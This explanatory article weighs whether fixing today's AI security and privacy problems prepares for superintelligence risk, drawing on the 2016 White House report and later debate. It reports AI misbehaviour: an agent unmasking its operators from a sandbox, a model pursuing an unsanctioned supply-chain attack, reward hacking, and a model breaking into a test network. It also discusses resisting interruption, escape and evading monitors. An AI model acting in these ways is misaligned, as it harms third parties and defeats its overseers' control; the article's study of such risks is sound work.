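# Whether work on today's AI security and privacy problems helps or hinders avoiding a later AI catastrophe

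## The question and where it came from

In October 2016 the White House said that fixing the security and privacy failures of today's AI is also a good way to prepare for a much more dangerous AI later. It attached a condition that later readers have tended to overlook, and people still argue about whether the claim is right.

The answer appeared in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. The council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI, then five months old, wrote the report. Its chairs were Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist serving as deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer,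 signed the covering letter. Most of the report covers other topics, such as drones, air traffic control, open data and hiring. Less than a page discusses superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field.

On that page the authors described how AI might design better AI, which would design better AI still, until machines far surpassed humans. In the worst version, humans lose control of their destiny or go extinct. The authors also described a more optimistic view, which they attributed to many researchers, of intelligent systems as helpers and teammates. The council itself expected general AI, a system as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, to be decades away. It thought that almost the same policies made sense whether or not the fears were justified, so worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

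The council then advised that the best way to build capacity for the speculative risks was to attack "the less extreme risks already seen today", including security, privacy and safety, "while investing in research on longer-term capabilities" and on ways to handle the problems these might bring. People who cite this sentence often leave out everything from "while" onward, which makes it seem to recommend present-day work as a substitute for work on superintelligence rather than alongside it.

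What the council had in mind for the research half is easier to find in a companion plan for federal AI research, which CRA (2016), the association of North American computing departments, noted had "received less press". A task force of NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, drafted it. One short paragraph there starts from the possibility that software will one day rewrite itself substantially without human programmers, and asks for research on four things:

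- monitors that check whether a system still behaves as its designers originally wanted
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value
- value frameworks that provably survive the system's changes to itself

Confinement is close to ordinary computer security. The other three are not, and nobody would arrive at them by patching today's products.

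The research half was thin even in 2016, though. The paragraph includes no funding for its list, and none of the main report's 23 recommendations mentions superintelligence. In three of them, the council asks officials or industry to watch for milestones in AI progress. In another, it asks for more "long-term" research, but there it meant research whose returns come too slowly for private firms to fund it.

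### Obama's remarks and the public comments

On 12 October, the date on the covering letter, *Wired* published an interview online in which Obama gave the advice more bluntly. He was guest-editing the magazine's November issue and, MIT News reported, had chosen Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him. Obama distinguished the "generalized" AI of science fiction from the "specialized" kind that was already "seeping into our lives", as Inverse quoted him.

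The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, reprinted Obama's exchange about superintelligence. Obama's example of a danger was an algorithm that teaches itself and whose only job is to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles. He treated the danger as coming from whoever gives the algorithm that job. He said he had told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry about hostile actors who penetrate systems. He saw this as conceptually no different from the cybersecurity work already under way, though the government would have to get better at it. For general AI, he said somebody should stand near the power cord.

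Obama saw "some prudence" in looking out for signs that general AI was coming, but he left it to later generations to see it coming and "figure it out". This position keeps the first half of the council's advice but replaces the second half, doing research now, with watching.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very advanced AI under control, called the outcome "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI "reasonable" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. It specifically praised the wording about investing in research on longer-term capabilities, so its approval is poor evidence that people worried about superintelligence were content with present-day work alone.

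The government had also asked the public for comments that summer. Felten and Lyons (2016) announced the result in September: 161 responses, from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies. Many had nothing to do with superintelligence. Elaine Chou, the main author of the comments from the Center for Democracy and Technology, had written about jobs and inequality, and was pleased to find those points in the final report. The responses that did touch on the long term, which MIRI excerpted, were all over the place:

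- Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios left to "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".
- Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient.
- Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reported that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, yet called safety research urgent and asked whether some settings needed limits on how fast machines make decisions.
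- Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on AI that learns its users' values, before serious problems occurred rather than after.
- Bostrom offered four research topics that he considered ready to start, including how to stop an AI from resisting interruption.

The council found a general consensus among respondents against broad regulation of AI, and Nate Soares of MIRI agreed. The argument in 2016 was mostly about research and what deserved attention.

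### The terms

A singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a runaway process in which AI builds better AI and quickly becomes far more capable than humans. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. The writer Vernor Vinge later supplied the name "singularity".

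Felten, a self-described skeptic, tells this history in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Part of his objection is mathematical. A quantity that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time. A bank balance growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and computing power, by the rule of thumb known as Moore's law, has doubled every 18 months. For growth to become infinite at some date, the doubling time would have to shrink to zero. Felten knew of virtually nothing in nature or society that grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run, with population growth climbing from 0.001% a year to 1%. Growth can't speed up forever, but most people would call a large enough jump in the rate a singularity anyway. The word is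 used loosely, and the worry about superintelligence doesn't depend on growth becoming infinite. The council itself noted that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after it had passed the human level.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a global scale, including loss of human control over AI. Existential risk is the part of it that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A cyberattack that left several continents without electricity for months would be a catastrophe, but humanity would presumably recover, which it could not do if machines took control permanently.

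Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because people have to turn their intentions into something a computer can optimise, and they can get the translation wrong. In an example the council took from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research paper of the time, a cleaning robot rewarded when it sees no mess may simply switch off its own vision. Soares made the same point to the White House. The concern was that a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what anyone meant, not that it would wake up and rebel like a machine in a Hollywood film.

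Present-day problems here are the security and privacy failures that AI systems already cause or suffer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has documented both kinds. One security problem is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants doctored material in a model's training data and so changes how the model later behaves. In October 2025 the institute, working with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. In a privacy experiment from April 2026, AI Security Institute staff ran an open-source AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions) inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together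 a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A loss-of-control scenario is a different kind of problem. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, which could result from abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. In the 2016 version of the scenario, computers ran many critical systems and humans could not take back control.

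Something related happened on a small scale in 2026, when AI agents at the AI Security Institute took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. In October the institute published an investigation into why the model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets victims through software or suppliers they rely on. The institute found and disclosed the incident, whereas in the catastrophic scenario nobody can step in. It is not obvious how to classify the case, because it was a present-day security failure but the institute headed its investigation "alignment failures".

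### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

The usual labels for the two sets of concerns are "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels bundle together four separate choices about what to work on:

- Capabilities: the AI systems of today, or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: effects on society now, or effects much further into the future.
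- Certainty: problems that people understand fairly well, or speculative ones.
- Extremity: harms of every size, or mainly the very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree. They are also connected, since anyone working on the largest harms will probably have to accept some speculation. But they diverge often enough to cause trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone found one author who defined "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI is, so the two terms weren't opposites. They also noticed that the White House report equates "long-term" concerns with concerns about general AI, which leaves out the lasting effects of simple systems. An algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality for generations, or slowly change what people regard as private.

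This confusion has produced arguments in which the two sides address different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who both work on AI risk, replied that Bostrom had never said it was coming soon. Bostrom's warnings were about the size of the danger, not its timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on such a danger now.

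A current case shows that the labels don't resolve much. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Its staff had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, analysed the likely threats to it, put the design through a security review and left no deliberate way in. They then had OpenAI's models attack it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

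Judged by the capabilities involved, this is a present-day problem because the model exists and the public can use a version of it. In 2016 it would have looked like a long-term problem.

The ability of AI systems to break into computer networks is relevant to both today's security problems and a possible later catastrophe. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The same ability also affects what much later systems could do if they got out of control, because breaking into a guarded network is one of the skills a system would need to escape or spread.

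The model succeeded twelve times out of twelve, which leaves little doubt about what it did in the test. It is much less clear how it would fare against a real company, since the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Thesis9 concluded that the result does not show that a user of the public version could use it to break into a real company.

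How extreme the harm from an AI's hacking ability is depends on who uses it and on what target. The harm could be the theft of one firm's files, an attack on a power grid or hospital system, or an AI breaking into networks for its own reasons. Two people may agree on every fact about a test of this ability, yet one calls the test "near-term" because the model already exists and the other calls it "long-term" because of where the ability could lead.

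### Four claims that people run together

When people argue about whether present-day work helps against catastrophic risk, they are usually making at least one of four claims, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for another.

The most direct claim is that work on present-day problems also reduces catastrophic risk. Transfer is the degree to which it does. Andrew Critch of MIRI made a version of this claim to the White House in 2016. Security engineers spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems, and Critch thought that researchers who would one day build general AI needed the same "security mindset", which the field of machine learning had too little of. Smith of the AAAI went further, arguing that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, so AI researchers could learn much from existing safety engineering.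 Transfer is high if Smith was right, but it could be low if a superintelligence differs in important ways from an aircraft or a power plant.

A separate claim is that the work builds capacity, which is the council's own word. Capacity is the people, institutions, laws and habits that can be used on a later problem. For instance, the council wanted regulators to have technical experts on their own staff. An agency that hires engineers to judge self-driving cars still has those engineers when a worse problem arises, even if none of the methods they used on cars transfer to it.

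Another claim is that present-day work displaces long-term work, meaning that some of the effort spent on it would otherwise have gone to long-term concerns. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, came close to this claim in his comments to the White House. He argued that profits from AI fund more AI research, and that this cycle can leave research on safety and ethics short of money where companies and most academic groups have no interest in it. Whether security and privacy work in particular draws effort away from catastrophic risk is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the same people would have done otherwise.

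These three claims can be combined in one inequality. Suppose an hour of present-day work does as much against catastrophic risk as *t* hours of direct work on that risk, builds capacity worth another *c* hours, and takes *d* hours away from direct work. It helps on balance when *t* + *c* is greater than *d*. To use invented numbers, if an hour spent protecting AI models from thieves is worth a quarter of an hour of direct work, adds no capacity, and takes a tenth of an hour away from direct work, it helps (0.25 against 0.10). If it takes away half an hour, it hurts. Two people who agree about transfer can therefore disagree about whether the work helps, because they may have different estimates of *c* or *d*. The value of *t* can also be negative, if the work makes the later danger worse.

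The remaining claim, known as the distraction argument, is the reverse one, that worry about the long term displaces present work. Hagemann made an early, similar complaint about doomsday scenarios, though he mainly feared that policymakers would overlook the benefits of ordinary AI. The researcher Kate Crawford gave the better-known version that same year, in a line that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, calling such worries "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". By contrast, some of those worried about superintelligence hold that its dangers are far greater than anything happening now. The distraction argument doesn't address whether present work helps or hinders avoiding a later catastrophe. Someone could accept that talk of superintelligence has caused work on present harms to be neglected, and also believe that such work is among the best protections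 against a catastrophe. The distraction would then worsen both the present harms and the risk of catastrophe.

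## The view that fixing today's problems is the best preparation

The National Science and Technology Council gave its reasons in only a few lines. Spelled out in full, the argument for present-day work looks something like this:

1. The right policies are nearly the same whether or not superintelligence is coming.
2. People who work on present-day problems find out whether their fixes work. People who work on a system that doesn't exist yet mostly don't.
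3. Solving present-day problems trains people and builds institutions that will still be there if something worse comes along.
4. Therefore, present-day work is the best way to prepare.

The claim about policies matters most because, if it is true, governments can choose a policy without settling how likely superintelligence is. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence is coming, a policy worth *A* in that case and *B* otherwise has an expected value of *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*. A policy with both the highest *A* and the highest *B* has the highest expected value whatever *p* is. If different policies are best in the two cases, the choice depends on *p*. To use invented numbers, a policy worth 10 if superintelligence is coming and −1 if it isn't has a positive expected value only when *p* is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

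The case for feedback rests on how often AI fails in ways that nobody predicted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on doctors having already recognized the condition. Engineers can learn from a mistake like that much more easily than from a thought experiment, because they can't run a thought experiment and find out that they were wrong.

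But feedback is only useful if there is time to act on it, so AI has to improve gradually enough for people to apply the lessons of one system to the next. Felten thought it would. One of his arguments, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten*, was that computers' chess ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. But a player 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, or about 1.8 games for every loss, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8. A player 1,000 points ahead should therefore win around 300 games for every loss. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a particular person, and it isn't obvious which is the better guide to danger.

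Work on today's problems could strengthen the weak links between governments and the people building AI, which Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* were holding back AI policy. Computer science had less of a tradition of dealing with policymakers than biotechnology or nuclear engineering did, and regulating self-driving cars forces the two groups to deal with each other. The National Science and Technology Council also thought that some skills would carry over, because people working on fairness and people working on safety both try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that justifies confidence in a system. This is plausible, but neither Baum nor the council measured it, and someone who is very good at auditing lending software may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

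Even if all the premises are true, they only show that present-day work is useful. Showing that it is best requires comparing it with direct work on superintelligence. By the inequality in the last section, an hour of present-day work beats an hour of direct work only if *t* + *c* is greater than 1. That could happen if most direct work is wasted for lack of feedback.

### Testing the claim on four policies

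One way to check the council's claim that both cases call for "almost exactly the same policies" is to pick some policies and ask what each would do in either case.

| Policy | If superintelligence is not coming | If it is |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | Helps people whose data has leaked | Helps if the reports also cover failures that leak no personal data |
| Securing model weights | Protects companies from thieves, and the public from criminals with stolen models | Keeps a dangerous model where people can watch it |
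| A pause on training | Delays useful products for little in return | Buys time, if everyone joins |
| A ban on biased hiring tools | Protects job applicants | Does almost nothing directly, but leaves behind people who can test models |

Securing model weights is the best example of work on today's problems that also prepares for later ones. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. A company has reason to guard them even if AI never gets much smarter. If AI does get much smarter, a thief could run a dangerous model with the safeguards removed and nobody monitoring it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect superintelligence, also count stolen weights among the shocks that a society should prepare for. But they favour releasing some models openly, and security can't protect weights that anyone can download.

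Breach notification laws make a company tell people when it has lost their data. Narayanan and Kapoor include a similar policy, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, among those that help whatever happens. The two have different triggers. If an AI agent got out of its sandbox without exposing anyone's personal data, that would be a very important incident, but there would be no customer to notify. Notices can also fail to inform people. In a post on the CITP blog, Ryan Amos, Mihir Kshirsagar, Felten and Narayanan observed that the settlement notices from the Yahoo and Equifax breaches looked a lot like phishing emails.

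A pause on training is the clearest counterexample to the council's claim, since it makes sense mainly if superintelligence is near. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that no leading lab joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Politicians are now considering milder measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California unveiled proposals in November that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs. The power to order a shutdown comes much closer than a shutdown itself to helping with both today's problems and a later catastrophe, because it causes little disruption until somebody uses it.

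The ban on biased hiring tools, by contrast, protects applicants from discrimination but has hardly any bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that removing bias and toxicity from training data may be a priority for someone worried about present harms but ineffective on some models of existential risk. The ban could still add capacity if the agency that enforces it hires people who know how to test AI models.

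One of the four policies serves both ends, breach notification partly does, and the pause and the hiring ban each make sense mainly in one case. The four aren't a random sample, and someone who had picked whistleblower protection and more technical staff for government would have found more overlap. The council's covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would broadly match human intelligence within 20 years. With that much time, a pause in 2016 would have been pointless even for someone who expected superintelligence eventually. The best policies for the two cases differ more as the dangerous systems get closer.

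Some people rejected the premise from the start. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), whose first version dates from the same year as the council's report, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn identified features that would make the politics of superintelligence different. From these they derived a list of considerations that long-term AI policy should give extra weight.

### Rubin's beneficial precaution

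In *Beneficial Precaution*, Rubin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, starts with officials who can't judge a technical dispute for themselves. Some specialists tell them that a catastrophe is coming, others call it science fiction, and they need a rule for what to do in the meantime. Rubin asks only that a policy would soften a singularity if one came, and that until then it brings immediate benefits or at worst minor drawbacks. A policy can pass this test without being the best choice both if a singularity comes and if it doesn't.

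Rubin takes the rule from climate change, which he says specialists disagreed about for roughly three decades. Governments could have spent those decades working on renewable energy, mass transit and intelligent buildings, all of which had other benefits. Rubin uses "singularity" to mean the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. He fears it could cause mass unemployment and enough inequality to destroy democracy. He proposes job retraining, more money for the arts, and schools that prepare people for leisure as well as work.

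The rule is sensible, and it would allow securing model weights but not a long pause. The comparison with climate is weaker than it looks, because renewable energy reduces the emissions that cause the problem, whereas retraining workers doesn't make a singularity less likely or easier to control. Rubin's measures would help people live with a singularity that went fairly well. Someone worried about losing control of AI would need to use the rule to draw up a different list.

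### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor defend present-day work without claiming that the same policies suit every kind of AI future. They think defences against one kind can make another worse. "AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which transforms society over decades while people stay in control of it. The change is slow because, after a new AI method is developed, somebody has to build a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electricity, and productivity did not visibly rise until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

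If AI spreads that slowly, there is time to respond to what goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prioritize resilience, a society's ability to keep functioning through a shock. They call many of their proposals "no regret" policies because they would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Examples include technical expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and a healthier free press.

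Other proposals, such as open model releases and competition among both AI companies and regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue these policies, but cautiously and ready to change course. They mostly oppose the alternative of limiting who can get powerful AI, for example through licences, which they call nonproliferation. It might contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power in a few companies and leave many products dependent on the same model and exposed to the same flaws.

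They also claim that defences against people who misuse AI will protect against misaligned AI too. Their example is phishing. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the real protection comes later, from mail filters and browser warnings. A mail filter works the same way whether a criminal or a rogue AI wrote the message.

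They accept the bets partly because they regard catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The comparison doesn't obviously support giving misalignment a lower priority. Astronomers kept tracking the asteroid because it might have been a real danger, and they could get their answer years before any impact.

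The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. It comes from the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and who expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. In their view, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals choosing a sepsis predictor, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. They cite a study which found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement.

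The AI Futures Project thinks that the AI labs themselves, along with governments and militaries, are the main groups that have to adopt AI before it becomes dangerous. The labs are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so the decades that factory owners needed are no guide to how fast labs will move. This is the part of the reply that matters most for preparation, because defences that a society builds up slowly, as AI spreads through its hospitals and offices, could then arrive too late. Both sides expect progress to be continuous, but the AI Futures Project points out that continuous progress can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

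Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined their position. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (now also the name of their newsletter), noted that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption to do harm. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on governments investing in resilience, which so far they have been reluctant to do. If that continues, the two expect governments to end up with "extraordinary" interventions that are more burdensome and less effective. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by asking:

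- whether it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet
- whether the burden falls on someone other than the person who would do the harm
- whether it bypasses the normal processes of government

A pause on training restricts companies because of harms that haven't happened. Whether it burdens the wrong people depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. A company is a bystander if the worry is that terrorists will use its model, but not if the worry is that the model itself will be dangerous, since the company is building it.

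The largest change came that summer. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September he wrote on Substack that human researchers are still a bottleneck in AI development, which is good because it gives people points at which to check the work. "Full" recursive self-improvement could remove those checks. Narayanan thought this closed loop would be a better target for regulation than the computing power used in training. He still doubts that the loop would produce superintelligence, since he thinks the real bottlenecks lie outside the lab, but a rule against fully automated AI research is aimed at the later danger.

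Some evidence on that condition appeared in November. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. The estimate is evidence of faster progress, which Narayanan treats as a separate step from recursive self-improvement. It doesn't show that AI can run the whole process without people.

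### Small harms that add up

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the slow harms of AI, such as growing inequality and the decline of the free press, deserve more attention than a machine takeover but are unlikely to be existential. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks these harms could be existential. Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" existential risk, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, from "accumulative" existential risk. Accumulative risk is "a gradual accumulation of critical AI-induced threats" (quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay), including severe vulnerabilities and the erosion of economic and political structures.

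A society could recover from any one of these harms, but the worry is that together they leave it unable to recover from the next shock. For example, a country where hackers have repeatedly got into the power grid and most people have stopped believing official warnings might not recover from a major cyberattack. Boudreaux, an expert at the think tank RAND whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, has similarly suggested that severe AI risk could emerge as a slow-moving disaster in which existing problems get worse.

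If Kasirzadeh is right, fixing present-day problems reduces existential risk directly, whether or not the same methods would work on a superintelligence. It would still matter which problems people fixed, because repairing a flaw that thousands of power stations share would reduce the risk far more than securing one shop's customer database. The argument also needs a reason to think the damage would be permanent, since societies have rebuilt after wars and plagues.

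### Problems that weak and strong systems share

Some alignment researchers went looking for overlap on purpose. In a 2015 essay Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued that the short-term and long-term challenges of AI safety had enough in common for technical research to help with both. The next year Steinhardt and five others, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper from which the council took its cleaning robot. They described five problems that a simple robot could have and that wouldn't obviously go away if the robot became much smarter:

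- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: the robot finds a way to collect its reward without cleaning.
- Oversight: people can't check everything the robot does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Changed conditions: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

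Baum made the same connection for general readers that autumn, using two cases in which a machine designed for one goal has a harmful side effect.

This version of the view is more careful than the council's because it gives a reason to expect that work on particular problems will help later, without claiming the same for present-day work in general. That reason wouldn't apply to most privacy breaches. A leaked customer list, for example, usually results from carelessness with data, which has little to do with an AI system's goals.

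The programme has had mixed results. Its greatest practical success came from work on oversight. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others trained systems by having people choose the better of two short clips of behaviour, and AI companies now train their chatbots with later versions of that method. Narayanan and Kapoor credit this kind of training with making models' output less harmful and less biased. But they call it extremely brittle as a defence against deliberate misuse, and expect it to remain so, because a model often has no access to the context of a request.

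Researchers have found many examples of reward hacking, including an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a system with this flaw would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Steinhardt and his co-authors seem to have chosen their problems well, since researchers still study them in far more capable systems. But the continued need for this research is also evidence that ten years of work on weaker systems didn't solve the problems.

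### Human frailty and checkpoints

People have made two further arguments, mostly in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reconstructed both as premises and conclusions to test them. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a pause.

The argument from human frailty starts from ordinary human limits, such as ignorance, recklessness and selfishness, in organisations as well as individuals. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

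1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. There are good reasons to do that anyway.
4. Therefore, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios about superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks come from familiar human failings, but they think the conclusion goes too far, because a good reason to work on human frailty doesn't rule out other work. People may also have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter. And it isn't clear that every disaster requires a failing, since researchers who don't know of each other's work could each do something reasonable and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. If a defender counts failing to coordinate as a human failing too, then every technological disaster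 counts as human frailty, and the advice to reduce frailty is no help in deciding what to do.

They also doubt that people can overcome their limits well enough, especially if humanity gets only one attempt. Leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about AI risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

The step from the first premise to the second has a further difficulty. Eliminating a necessary cause would eliminate the risk, but only reducing the cause may achieve much less. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten labs each have an independent 10% chance of making a fatal mistake. The chance that at least one does is 65%. Making five of the labs perfectly safe only lowers it to 41%.

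The checkpoints argument, which is more optimistic, holds that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several points at which they could have stopped. They would have to build it, give it control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its energy and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and would turn the computers off. Schmidt has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

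Swoboda and colleagues don't expect the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists to hold, because such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, copy itself to many locations, and hack into systems without authorization. This objection depends on the definition of superintelligence. A system that is better than people at nearly everything can't necessarily get through every barrier, and how good the barriers are depends partly on present-day security work. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's results against the AI Security Institute's simulated network make the hacking more plausible.

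They see more promise in the earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build the system at all. This would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree to stop. But models have gained new abilities unexpectedly, and developers still understand little of how their models work. Companies under competitive pressure also have a reason to play down the danger. Swoboda and colleagues take the labs' response to the 2023 letter as a sign that they wouldn't stop when the stakes were highest. An emergency shutdown law of the kind proposed in California could take that decision away from the labs, but officials would still need a way to tell which model to shut down.

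## The view that today's fixes miss the later danger or add to it

MIRI welcomed the White House report in 2016 but has since become much more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) write that MIRI's researchers expect human extinction if companies build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

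Some critics deny that fixes to today's systems, such as patching a chatbot that leaks data, would together protect against a superintelligence. Their argument is not a reason to skip those fixes. Other critics argue that some of this work speeds up the development of dangerous systems or makes people feel safer than they are. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

### Only one attempt

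Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a Before, when no AI could kill everyone even if it tried, and an After, when one could. Engineers can only test their methods Before, but the methods have to work After. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for their book, they compare this to choosing a dictator. Citizens could test a candidate, Bob, by making him the mock dictator of one town. But Bob would know the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

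Researchers might get round this by tricking a weaker AI into thinking it could take over, and training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI people can fool is not the one they need to worry about. To apply what they learn from it to a much smarter system, they argue, researchers need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it develops, and the first real test of that theory comes when a mistake would be fatal. The case for present-day work relied on feedback about whether fixes work. On this view, feedback from a weaker AI doesn't show whether the fixes would work on a much smarter one.

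In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky draws precedents for artificial superintelligence (ASI) from space probes. NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, most likely because fuel and oxidizer had leaked past a valve and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced. NASA had designed the earlier Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could correct mistakes remotely. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The equivalent worry for AI is that a mechanism people rely on to correct faults, such as an off switch or a model that monitors other models, could itself be faulty.

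Yudkowsky claims that people won't learn enough about superintelligence from weaker AI. Critics sometimes take him to mean that they can learn nothing from it, which he says he has never meant. Similarly, NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, which kept the Mars Observer from failing sooner but didn't prevent its failure.

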